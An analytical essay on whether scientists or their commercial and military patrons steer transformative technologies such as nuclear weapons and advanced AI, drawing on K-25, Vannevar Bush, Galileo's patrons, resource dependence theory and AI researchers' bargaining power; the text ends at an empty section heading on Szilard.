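# Who Steers a Transformative Technology: Scientists' Dependence on Commercial and Military Patrons

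## What scientists need from patrons, and what there is to steer

A transformative technology changes the conditions of life or power across a whole society. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. Scientists and engineers find the ideas behind such technologies, but governments, armed forces, companies and investors usually hold the money, machines and authority needed to build them. People who study this disagree about which group decides whether development heads toward or away from a dangerous outcome, and some think neither does.

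The atomic bomb shows how wide the gap between idea and object can be. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street when it occurred to him that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could keep a nuclear reaction going by itself. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an online exhibit of his papers, includes his recollection of the moment: he did not yet see how to find such an element, "but the idea never left me." The thought cost him nothing. Testing it was another matter. Szilard considered beryllium and iodine, but according to Physics World he had no research funds for a systematic search. (Neither would have worked. Physicists discovered the splitting of uranium, on which the bomb depends, only at the end of 1938.)

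A decade after Szilard's walk, the US government was building K-25, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for separating the rare uranium-235 from the common uranium-238. It also relied on a simple principle, that lighter molecules in a gas pass through a porous barrier slightly more readily than heavier ones. Each pass separates very little, so the plant needed 2,892 stages in a row, in a U of four-storey buildings almost half a mile long. OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a history from the US Department of Energy's technical information office, gives a workforce of 12,000 and a cost of $500 million, roughly a quarter of the whole bomb project's cost and five times the original estimate. It was the largest building in the world at the time, and the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* adds that nobody could be sure at the outset that the process would work on such a scale.

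Szilard belonged to a knowledge elite, the scientists and engineers whose rare expertise a new technology depends on. Its members need not agree about anything. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community", by contrast, for a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and a policy aim, and whom governments consult when they are uncertain.

A patron is whoever supplies the resources for research and can withhold them. A commercial patron is a company, investor or customer that pays because it expects a profit. A military patron is an armed force or state security agency that funds, buys or commands technical work. Some patrons are neither, such as a health ministry that pays for cancer research. Researchers are resource-dependent when they need something important that the supplier may refuse and few others can provide. Patrons can also depend on researchers, since no government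 in 1942 could have bought a uranium enrichment plant like K-25 ready-made.

### Merchants, soldiers and sages

An older vocabulary for these parties comes from *Merchant, Soldier, Sage* (2012), by David Priestland, an Oxford historian of communism. Priestland divided the societies of all periods into "castes", meaning loose occupational groups rather than hereditary ones like India's. According to his definition, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, castes pursue their own economic advantage but are also "embodiments of ideas and lifestyles" that they often try to impose on everyone else. The merchant's values are commercial, the soldier's aristocratic and military, the sage's bureaucratic or creative. Workers and peasants make up a fourth group. Priestland argued that merchants had dominated the rich countries since the 1970s, that their dominance caused the crash of 2008, and that sages ought to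 restrain them.

Reviewers liked the book better than the theory. In a review also titled *Merchant, Soldier, Sage*, Bosworth (2012) called much of the book great fun but weak on causation, because Priestland switched between grand generalisation and individual cases. Blackburn, in *Route to conflict?*, thought it looked like a history of elites that barely features workers and leaves out religious belief. In The Independent's review, *Merchant, Soldier, Sage*, T. H. Barrett, a historian of East Asia, traced the scheme to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately simplified pure cases used to compare untidy real ones. Barrett thought it fitted China poorly, because the warrior and the sage there were often the same person.

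That last objection applies well beyond China. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, was both an expert and a patron. Many founders of AI companies are researchers who now employ other researchers. Bosworth joked that Priestland himself, an academic with a popular publisher, was a sage-merchant. Priestland also defined sages so broadly, on Blackburn's account, that they include civil servants and lawyers, which puts the official who signs a grant in the same caste as the physicist who applied for it. Merchant, soldier and sage are therefore best treated as names for roles, since one person can play two at once, and they do not explain who prevails.

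### Five decisions

Steering a technology involves at least five decisions: whether work starts, what people study, how fast they go, how they use the result, and whether they stop. Different people can make each of these decisions, as they did at K-25.

An expert review committee reported in early December 1942 that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success. The executive committee of the government's uranium programme agreed, and President Franklin Roosevelt approved the plant on December 28. Researchers at Columbia University and engineers at the M. W. Kellogg company decided what to study day to day as they searched for a usable barrier material. The army and its contractors set a fast pace. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* notes that construction began before the process design was finished. The builders started with the power station,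 partly because the government could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity supplier, if diffusion failed. In 1945, Harry Truman's government and the armed forces decided how to use the uranium. A later generation of officials decided to end production at the original plant in 1964, nineteen years after Roosevelt's death.

Roosevelt's power to decide whether the project started was a control right, the recognised authority to make a decision when the parties disagree. The people working on the barrier had no such authority. But the plant was useless without a barrier, a solution was not in sight until late 1944, and the people who might find one were hard to replace. These conditions could have given them leverage, which is the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. However, the barrier was late because it was hard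 to make, and OSTI records no threat to withhold it.

A claim such as "the scientists steered the bomb" or "the army steered the bomb" is therefore too broad to test until we know which decision the speaker means.

### From princely courts to wartime laboratories

In late Renaissance Europe, the people we would now call scientists depended largely on princes for their living. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and in 1610 left his university post for their court. The economic historian David (2001), in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, asked why such men began to publish their discoveries when alchemists, craftsmen and merchants had long kept theirs secret. Part of his answer is that natural philosophy had become too mathematical for princes to judge. A prince who could not tell a good mathematician from a fraud had to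 rely on the man's reputation among other mathematicians, and he had to share his work with them to earn it. David's other explanation is that political authority in Europe was fragmented, so rival patrons had to compete for the same clients, which gave the clients more money and autonomy. More generally, resource dependence is weaker where several patrons want the same expert.

By the early twentieth century, large companies ran their own laboratories, where researchers were employees and the firm had the right to exploit their findings. In the United States, industry and government together spent $140 million on research in 1930 and $309 million in 1940. Spending by universities and colleges rose from $20 million to $31 million, so industry and government spent seven times as much as they did in 1930 and about ten times as much in 1940.

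Then the war made the state the dominant patron. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Bush directed, brought thousands of scientists in universities and private industry into war work under strict secrecy. By 1945 American scientists had grown used to public money on a new scale and to the controls that came with it.

### Bush's bargain

Roosevelt had asked Bush in November 1944 how the government might support research in peacetime. Bush (1945) replied in *Science—the Endless Frontier* with what amounts to a bargain. The public would pay for basic research, which scientists pursue without a practical use in view, and scientists would go on choosing the problems. Bush wrote that progress came from free minds "working on subjects of their own choice". Paying for this research was in the public's own interest, because new medicines, industries and weapons all draw on a stock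 of basic knowledge, which Bush called "scientific capital". Universities added to this stock, while industry and government laboratories mostly applied it, but the universities were falling behind.

Bush laid down five principles for the agency that would hand out the money:

- Its funds should be stable over a period of years.
- Citizens with an understanding of research should run it.
- It should pay outside institutions and operate no laboratories of its own.
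- Those institutions should keep control of their policy, staff, methods and scope of research.
- The agency should answer to the president and Congress.

Bush thought institutional control "of the utmost importance", and people remember the phrase about free choice best. But this freedom was limited. Congress would earmark money for separate divisions, including medicine, the natural sciences and defence, and the agency would decide which institutions received it. A physicist could choose a problem but had no say in how much the country spent on physics. None of the five principles gave scientists a say in how anyone used their results.

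For weapons research, Bush proposed a defence division with about five civilian members and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Congress would fund it directly, and it could start long-range military projects itself, while the services went on improving the weapons they had. If Congress had adopted this plan, civilian scientists would have helped decide which new weapons to study.

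Congress instead argued for five years before creating the National Science Foundation in 1950. The president appointed its director, although Bush had wanted the foundation's own members to choose. By then other agencies were also funding research. France Córdova, a later director of the foundation, names the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and, for medicine, the National Institutes of Health in her foreword to the reprint of Bush's report. Cold War scientists therefore had several public patrons, including the navy. Carnegie Science, a research institution Bush once headed, still credits him with the template for American science policy over the rest of the century: public funding, independent execution and review on merit. That seems a fair description of how agencies gave out grants, but it fits projects like K-25 less well, because the researchers there never chose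 the problem.

### Investors and cloud companies

Venture capital gave researchers another source of funding. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies that have yet to make a profit, and usually get votes or board seats in return. A researcher with an idea can then do without a university, a large employer or a ministry, but must share ownership of the company with the investors.

At first, AI research needed little more than this. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the design from which today's large language models descend. Most of them worked at Google, but the team trained its best translation models in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most demanding models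 had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which compounds to about a thousandfold over eight years. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could pay.

Companies now build most of the leading models, and the modern counterpart of K-25 is the data centre. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates them from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It also estimates that the typical capital cost of such sites is $44 billion per gigawatt of server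 power, and that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The researchers who design the models seldom own these places. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. A cloud company is an unusual patron because it charges for its support, whereas a prince paid the scientists he supported. But it can still withhold a resource that the researchers cannot do without.

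AI companies can rent computing power from several suppliers, much as Renaissance mathematicians could seek patronage from several princes. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Having several patrons gave the mathematicians autonomy, but it is less clear that having several suppliers does the same for AI companies, because Google and SpaceXAI also develop competing models.

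### Three views of who steers

One view is that patrons decide, because they can overrule experts by withholding the money and machines they need. A second view is that experts have more power, because patrons cannot build a new technology, or even judge it, without them. A third is that competition determines what both do, because each company or state expects a rival to go ahead if it holds back, so patrons and experts end up doing whatever keeps them competitive.

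## The view that patrons decide

The argument that patrons decide starts with how unequally the two sides depend on each other. A laboratory that loses its funding usually closes, whereas a government or large company that loses one laboratory can often pay for another. Researchers know this, so they propose projects they expect the patron to like, and the patron gets its way without making threats or giving orders.

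### Resource dependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from the study of companies. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argues that to understand what an organisation does, one should look first at the outsiders who supply what it needs, and that its managers make less difference than people think. One of the book's case studies is about American defence contractors under government control.

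They took their basic rule from the sociologist Richard Emerson. As Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains it, A depends on B more if A badly wants something that B controls, and less if A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A is simply A's dependence on B. TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory*, an entry in an online guide to theories, lists three things that determine this power:

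- Importance: how badly the organisation needs the resource. Pfeffer and Salancik's test was whether it could keep functioning without the resource, so a small item in the budget can still be critical.
- Discretion: how freely the supplier can decide who gets the resource and on what terms.
- Alternatives: whether the organisation can get the resource from anyone else.

By all three measures, a theoretical physicist with a blackboard depends little on her patron. She needs a salary and some colleagues, but she could go on thinking for months without either. If she has tenure, the university has little discretion, because it cannot stop her pay when it dislikes her topic. She also has alternatives, because many other universities employ theorists. Her patron therefore has little influence over what she studies, but she cannot build anything with only a blackboard.

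An AI company might rent all its computing power from one cloud company. The resource is critical, because training stops when access stops. Alternatives are poor, because a rival supplier may have no spare chips and may need to build a data centre first. The supplier's discretion depends on the contract. A supplier that has promised capacity for five years at a fixed price has much less leverage than one that can cancel at a month's notice. Bush's plan for stable, multi-year research funds would have protected universities in the same way.

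Pfeffer and Salancik argued that dependence turns into decisions mainly through the choice of leaders. Those who control critical resources use their power to influence who runs the organisation, and they tend to prefer people like themselves. A patron that has helped to choose a laboratory's director may never need to interfere in its research. Giving way to a patron also leads to further demands, because a patron that has succeeded once expects to succeed again.

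Organisations can resist a supplier by finding others, merging with it, or creating the impression that they have already done what it asked. But as Nienhüser points out, Pfeffer and Salancik described these options without working out when an organisation will comply and when it will resist. This is a serious gap for anyone asking whether researchers will stand up to a patron.

Nienhüser nevertheless judged the theory well confirmed. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, were more guarded. They examined every article in 29 leading journals that had cited the 1978 book by 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it only as a passing reference to power or resources. Pfeffer himself had complained that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. When researchers tested specific hypotheses drawn from the theory, about mergers, joint ventures, company boards and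 the replacement of executives, the results largely supported them. This is decent evidence that dependence affects how companies behave towards one another, but weaker evidence about whether physicists change their research to suit the military.

Wry and colleagues also stressed two parts of the theory that the argument for patrons' control tends to leave out. An organisation with several suppliers cannot satisfy all their conflicting demands, which gives it some room for choice. Two parties can also have power over each other, as the army and the barrier researchers at K-25 perhaps did. Patrons decide only if they need the researchers less than the researchers need them.

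### When companies take over an idea

Good scientists can often choose between employers, and some employers offer a great deal of freedom, so it is not obvious why scientists should end up under direction. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers an economic model of when they should. In the model, an idea must pass through several stages, and it yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds.

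At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does nothing for the product. Nobody knows in advance which one the scientist will enjoy more, but the chance that it is the practical one is α. A scientist who is free to choose will work for a wage of R, but would want an extra z to follow the strategy he or she enjoys less.

The one difference between universities and companies is that a university can credibly commit to letting scientists choose their strategy. Scientists would not believe the same promise from a company, because once the owner sees which strategy pays, she will insist on it, for instance by buying laboratory equipment that suits only one kind of experiment. They foresee this and ask for more money. The chance that they will have to do work they dislike is 1 − α, so the company must pay R + (1 − α)z.

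Let W stand for what success at the current stage is worth. At the last stage W is simply V, and at earlier stages it is the value of holding an idea that is ready for the next stage. With one scientist at work, the expected values are:

- Company: pW − R − (1 − α)z
- University: αpW − R

The company's figure is higher by (1 − α)(pW − z), so the company is the better place for the work whenever the expected gain from the practical strategy, pW, exceeds the burden of imposing it, z. W rises with every completed stage because less remains to go wrong. Once the company is the better place for an idea, it therefore remains so until the product is finished.

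An example with invented figures shows the switch. A product worth $6 million needs four stages, and the practical strategy has a 50% chance of success at each. A scientist will work for $100,000 if she can choose her strategy. She has a 60% chance of preferring the practical one, and would want another $250,000 to follow the one she likes less. To have her follow the practical strategy regardless, the company must pay her $100,000 plus 40% of $250,000, or $200,000. The calculation works backwards from the last stage, where the company expects half of $6 million, minus her $200,000 wage, or $2.8 million. This becomes the value of success at stage three.

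| Stage | Value of success | Expected value at a university | Expected value at a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $2,800,000 |
| 3 | $2,800,000 | $740,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 2 | $1,200,000 | $260,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The company does better than the university when half the value of success exceeds $250,000, which is true from stage two onwards. At stage one the company would only break even, while the university would come out $20,000 ahead. If the product were worth more, the switch to company ownership should come earlier. At $12 million, for example, success at stage one would be worth $1.15 million, and the company should own the idea from the start.

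These calculations show when a company should take over to produce the greatest total value. Aghion and colleagues worried that companies take over sooner than that. In a version of the model with several scientists at each stage, they took an idea that needed eight stages and assumed for simplicity that academic scientists cost nothing. The best arrangement kept the first three stages in universities and gave a 7.8% chance of a finished product. If a company bought the idea as soon as it was worth anything to a buyer, only the first stage stayed in a university and the chance fell to 4.4%, because a company paying higher wages hired too few scientists. At stage two it would employ about two and have a 20% chance of success, compared with 50% in a university.

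Some companies give researchers freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that Google and 3M reportedly let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They explain this by the effort that supervision takes. An owner has to work to learn which strategy is the practical one, and she works harder at it as the payoff gets closer. A company can therefore resemble a university while an idea is at an early stage and become stricter later, without a change of owner or philosophy.

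The evidence for the model is modest. In a 2004 study of recent biology PhDs who held several job offers, Scott Stern found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. Aghion and colleagues suspect that this understates the difference, since scientists who would never work for a company do not seek offers from one. They also cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core line of business between its first business plan and three years after going public. This fits the claim that companies develop ideas along narrow lines, but they admit it is not a sharp test.

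A larger difficulty is that the model assumes much of what the patrons' side needs to prove. It assumes that scientists have no money of their own, that the supply of them is unlimited, and that the owner can always make them comply. Scientists in the model are therefore easy to replace and have no leverage. They also care about whether their work is enjoyable but have no opinion about what it will do to the world. The model does add an account of timing. If owners do have this authority, they have most reason to use it when a technology is close to working, which is also when its dangers become easier to see.

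The paper is about companies, but similar reasoning may apply to armed forces. A government at war can place enormous value on a weapon, and in the model a larger prize justifies taking control earlier. The researchers at K-25 worked on a problem that others had set while the process was still unproven.

### Must you be the decision-maker?

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, examines how Leo Szilard and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr failed to change how governments used and controlled nuclear weapons, even though both had access to powerful people. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a short review written with AI in mind, quotes the report's main lesson that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker." Prestige, expertise, access and good arguments are not enough, because the people in charge can ignore them.

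Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, an essay that Lerangis drew from the same research, compares Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for weapons research that would answer directly to the president. He gathered support in the armed forces, in Congress and from Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins, then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He defended his new authority fiercely. When the physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed for faster work on fission, Bush told him that he "was running the show" and that Lawrence could either follow the official procedure or stay outside.

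According to Palladium, Bush succeeded because he understood the state better, was better placed within it, and had organised people behind him. He also asked for less than Szilard, who wanted a say in both weapons development and policy. Bush wanted control over development and generally left policy to the generals and statesmen. His case suggests that an expert can become a decision-maker, but the authority he won did not extend to how the weapons were used.

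Bush's success counts against the strong form of the thesis. In 1940 Roosevelt, not Bush, was the decision-maker, yet Bush got the agency he wanted. Burja and Lerangis could answer that they wrote "reliably", and that one good meeting doesn't guarantee another. This is fair, but it makes the claim much weaker, because most people in any government, including many with formal authority, cannot reliably get what they want.

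Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, made a different objection in a comment on Langosco's review. He thought Burja and Lerangis were right about the atomic scientists but had generalised from a single case. To be fair, he argued, an assessment should also include the experts who helped bring about nuclear and biological arms control in the early 1970s, and other advisers who succeeded. His logic is right, because one failure can show that expertise does not guarantee influence but not how often experts fail.

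His counterexample has its own complication. In a review of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book on Cold War arms control, *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) reports that experts who advised the government and argued publicly for arms control also worked privately for weapons-makers. If so, some of the experts who restrained the patrons were also paid by them.

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argued that the United States would probably not have rushed to build the atomic bomb if many scientists had not called for it and volunteered to work on it. He thought it plausible that they brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Nobody can check that estimate, and Palladium credits the American acceleration to an official 1941 British report. But Belfield's claim is compatible with Burja and Lerangis's, because the scientists may have had a large influence on whether and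 how fast the work went ahead and very little on what happened to the finished weapon.

Langosco accepted a weaker reading of the report, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work in, and was sympathetic to the stronger reading but not fully convinced. The weaker reading is easier to defend, and Bush's career supports it. But it also considerably weakens the view that patrons decide, because if an expert who understands Washington can get a decision changed, patrons do not settle everything.

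A reader named Ramiro, replying to Langosco, suggested that the experts who succeeded elsewhere were no more influential than Bohr and Szilard, and that governments' interests happened to be closer to what those experts recommended. Langosco found this plausible, and it probably is. But this reasoning can explain away any success, because it takes experts' failures as evidence that the patron decided and assumes that when they succeed, the patron wanted the same thing.

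### Predictions for the five decisions

The claim that patrons decide can therefore be tested only where patrons and experts wanted different things and a record from the time shows what each wanted. In such cases, it has definite implications for each of the five decisions.

| Decision | What should happen if patrons decide | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether work starts | Large projects begin when a patron sees a use for them, however long experts have urged them. | Experts keep a project from starting although a patron wants it and can pay. |
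| What people study | Researchers choose freely at first, then follow the patron's priorities as a product or weapon gets closer. | Researchers keep to their own subjects after the money moves elsewhere, or stay free late in development. |
| How fast they go | Budgets and the patron's deadlines set the pace, within technical limits. | Researchers slow the work down for safety's sake against the patron's wishes. |
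| How they use the result | The patron decides and treats expert advice as optional. | Experts impose a limit on use that the patron opposed and cannot easily remove. |
| Whether they stop | Work ends when the patron loses interest, and continues if some researchers leave. | Work ends because researchers refuse to go on, although the money is still there. |

Resource dependence theory also predicts that in a serious clash, the patron will replace the person in charge and keep the plan. A laboratory director who defies the main patron and keeps both the job and the funding would be evidence against the theory, unless another patron had stepped in.

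Persuasion is harder to judge. When a president approves a project after hearing from scientists, he makes the decision, but they may have given him the reason. If he gained something he already wanted, such as a weapon in wartime, his decision is easy to reconcile with the view that patrons decide. It is harder to reconcile if he gave up something he valued when only the experts were pressing him to.

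## The view that experts hold the stronger hand

Emerson's rule about dependence applies to patrons too. A government or company that badly wants a new technology depends on the people who can make it, even more so if it cannot hire anyone else. Aghion and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming an unlimited supply of scientists. Without that assumption, experts may have a good deal of power because they are scarce, patrons compete for them, and patrons learn from them what is possible and what is dangerous.

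### Veblen's engineers

The American economist Thorstein Veblen made the boldest claim about scarcity in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He argued that modern industry had become a single system, in which railways, power stations, steelworks and oilfields needed one another to keep running. Early factory owners had often designed their own machinery, but by Veblen's time owners understood so little of the technology that bankers paid consulting engineers to judge whether a business was sound. Veblen thought the owners distrusted the engineers but could not do without them.

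Veblen concluded that a general strike of technical specialists would bring down the existing order, although the strikers would make up only "a minute fraction of one per cent" of the population. He thought the owners kept control "on sufferance of the engineers". He hoped the engineers would use this power, because he believed owners held back production to keep prices high. He wrote that engineers with a free hand could raise output by 300% to 1,200%, but he gave no source for this range. According to Stabile's *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (1987), Veblen had earlier looked to workers to change society, and he shifted to engineers as they became more politically active.

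Veblen's last chapter is much more cautious. In it he assured the owners, with some irony, that they were "secure, just yet". Engineers worked in scattered groups, mostly contented, for employers who could fire them. The American public trusted businessmen and thought of technicians as over-specialised cranks. Engineers could paralyse industry within a few weeks, but to run it afterwards they would need public consent and the active help of workers in transport and the main industries. Without these, a strike would bring only a short period of hardship.

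An employer can replace any one engineer but not all of them at once, so engineers have leverage only if they act together. They can also stop industry much more easily than they can run it. This was a serious weakness in Veblen's plan for a new economic order, but it matters less for researchers who think a technology is too dangerous to build, because they don't need a plan for running anything.

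### Scarce AI researchers

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) made a similar case about AI researchers. He began with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that individual researchers had a lot of power because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

Belfield defined bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side by refusing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own losses. A company may lose months of work when a leading researcher quits, while the researcher may lose very little if competitors are hiring.

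He took five conditions for workers' success from labour economics and thought that four of them favoured AI researchers:

- Technology companies' products need constant upkeep, so managers cannot easily sit out a dispute, and companies that serve the public fear bad publicity.
- The work needs rare skills, and a company cannot carry on with a skeleton crew.
- Demand for researchers exceeded supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
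- Researchers were fairly willing to act together, as several protests between 2013 and 2019 had shown.

The legal and institutional setting favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that restricted what they could say in public, even after they left their jobs.

Belfield also described researchers as possible "veto players", a political science term for people whose agreement is necessary for a change. Few American AI organisations were then developing autonomous weapons for the government. For that to change, he argued, the government, the companies' managers and the researchers would all have to agree. Change is less likely when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each group is united. But this probably overstates the researchers' position, because managers don't need the consent of unwilling employees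 if they can hire willing ones. The researchers' veto therefore weakens as replacements become easier to find.

Belfield found estimates of the AI talent pool ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people, so it was unclear how scarce researchers were. He expected universities to train many more, though demand might grow just as fast. He also worried that newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences would be less united. Companies would need fewer rare skills as they moved from research to routine implementation. They also have less need for those skills when they can hand research over to AI systems. High salaries are ambiguous evidence of researchers' power, since they show how much companies want researchers but also give researchers more to lose by leaving.

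### Galileo and his patrons

Scarce experts gain more if several patrons want them. David argued that princes could not judge mathematics for themselves, and he also explained in economic terms how rivalry among courts helped scientists. He repeated this explanation in *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (2008).

Princes wanted both useful work and prestige from learned men. The useful work included maps, machinery and calculations for artillery, which a prince might prefer to keep secret. A celebrated astronomer made the court look magnificent, but only if people heard of him, so princes who wanted prestige had a reason to let their scientists publish. An astronomer also added less to a prince's standing if the court next door had a better one.

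Economists call it "common agency" when several patrons, or principals, compete for the services of the same agent. Few courts paid a scientist enough to stop him looking for other patrons. Each patron knew that the scientist might use the patron's support to please somebody else, and so had little reason to pay heavily for exclusive service. The scientist was therefore free to build a wider reputation and had a motive to do so.

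The terms the scientist got also depended on what his patrons wanted. A new discovery could not glorify every prince equally, so his services to different princes were substitutes. David drew on the economist Lars Stole's theoretical result that agents get better terms when their services to different patrons are substitutes than when they are complements.

A simplified example, with invented figures, shows why. A mathematician will work for as little as 100 ducats a year. One prince values the prestige of employing him at 500 ducats, and another at 400. A prince with no rival could hire him for 100. If both princes bid, his pay rises to about 400, when the second prince gives up. If he is instead designing a drainage scheme that will help both territories whoever pays for it, each prince has a reason to wait for the other to hire him, and his pay may stay close to 100.

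Galileo's career fits this account well. In a letter from the first half of 1609, which Thompson (2009) quoted in an astronomy podcast, he wrote that he would invent much more "if I had more leisure, and were able to employ more workmen". That August he gave a telescope to the doge of Venice. The University of Cambridge's *Sidereus Nuncius* reports that his reward was his post at the University of Padua for life, at more than twice the salary. But the terms ruled out any further pay rise, and Galileo began to look elsewhere.

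Venice, a maritime republic, valued the telescope for its practical uses. The moons of Jupiter had none, but the University of Oxford's *Immortal fame* explains that Galileo could offer a ruler lasting fame by naming them after him. He called them the Medicean stars and sent Grand Duke Cosimo II de' Medici, his former pupil, the book announcing them and the telescope he had used. David notes that he also urged Cosimo to give telescopes to other European rulers so that they could see the moons. Every court that saw them would add to the reputation of both men. Galileo gained the post named in the title of Museo Galileo's *Chief Mathematician and Philosopher to the Grand Duke of Tuscany (1610-1611)*.

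Grand Duke Cosimo still had to decide whom to believe. Galileo complained to the astronomer Johannes Kepler in an August 1610 letter, which Famous Trials reproduces, that a leading philosopher from Pisa had argued in front of Cosimo that the new planets did not exist.

Galileo's success came from more than openness. *Proprietary Discovery*, an essay by the historian Mario Biagioli about secrecy and the telescope, attributes his stardom to a monopoly. Having a princely patron also did not protect him from everyone. In 1634, a year after the Inquisition condemned him, Galileo repeated a remark by a Jesuit mathematician in Rome that if he had kept the Jesuits' favour, he could have written whatever he liked, even about the motion of the earth (also in Famous Trials). The remark is second-hand, and it suited Galileo to believe it. But if it is even partly right, his freedom to publish depended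 on the Jesuits' favour as well as on the patrons who paid him.

David thought that scientists' advantage had since shrunk. As patrons came to value science more for its uses than its prestige, more of the benefit went to them and less to the individual scientist. Rivalry between patrons probably helps weapons scientists least, because a physicist on a secret project cannot invite bids from a foreign government. An AI researcher moving between companies does not face that obstacle.

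### Who tells the patron what it wants?

So far the patron has known what it wants. Often it doesn't, and then experts can influence a decision without withholding anything.

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the standard account of epistemic communities. Their members may come from different professions, but they share four things:

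- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy aim, which they presumably think will make people better off

Haas described how such a group gains influence. A crisis, or a scientific finding that reaches the news, makes officials realise that they do not understand a problem. When scientists suggested that chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, for example, governments could not work out the consequences, so they asked specialists. The specialists' explanation of the causes affected which policies seemed sensible and even what officials took their country's interests to be. If some of the specialists took posts in ministries or international agencies, their understanding of the problem could outlast the crisis. There were plenty of such posts. The number of scientific and technical staff in the US federal government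 rose from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983.

In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) recounts an example from trade policy. Governments did not at first think of trade agreements as covering services, and they leaned towards protecting their own industries. A group of experts persuaded them to include services in the world trade talks. Once governments accepted the idea, the experts' influence faded. Other cases in the literature include whaling, banking rules and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

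How often experts have this effect is much less clear. Haas acknowledged that earlier studies had found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and short-lived at best. When experts disagreed, politics tended to settle the question. He also set out two theories of why leaders listen: that they defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, or that they defer only to advice that serves aims they already have. The second is close to Ramiro's suggestion about the successful atomic advisers. Haas answered that in a crisis, leaders may not know which course serves their own interests, so they cannot use their existing aims to decide which expert to follow. This seems right for new problems, but less so once everyone has worked out what they stand to gain or lose.

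The evidence is also weak because, as Cross complained, most researchers had examined single cases instead of comparing many. One scholar she discusses admitted to choosing an easy test on purpose. People are also more likely to write about a group of experts that got its way. Cross hypothesized that united communities have more influence than divided ones, but said this needed comparative research.

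There is good reason to expect her to be right, because a patron can check one expert against another. When physicists pressed Vannevar Bush about nuclear fission, he commissioned a report from the National Academy of Sciences and then, according to Palladium, another report on that report. This protects a patron from a single mistaken or self-interested adviser, but not from a mistaken belief that all the qualified advisers share.

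### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, worried about dependence in both directions. In his farewell address of January 17, 1961, he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", meaning the combination of large armed forces and a permanent arms industry.

A few paragraphs later, Eisenhower warned of two dangers in research, according to the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. The first was that federal jobs, project grants and "the power of money" might come to dominate the country's scholars. A government contract, he said, was already becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity." The opposite danger, which he considered just as great, was that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite." He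 thought statesmen should keep these forces in balance.

Reporters blurred the distinction between Eisenhower's two warnings about research almost at once. Eaton's wire story that day, *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address* (1961), described a single "military-scientific industrial elite". The warnings were separate, though, and they correspond closely to the first two views of who steers. Eisenhower named no scientist and no policy that experts had captured, so the speech is weak evidence that experts had taken control. It does show that a president who had commanded more resources than almost any other patron in history thought they could.

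### Szilard's Bund and the question of legitimacy

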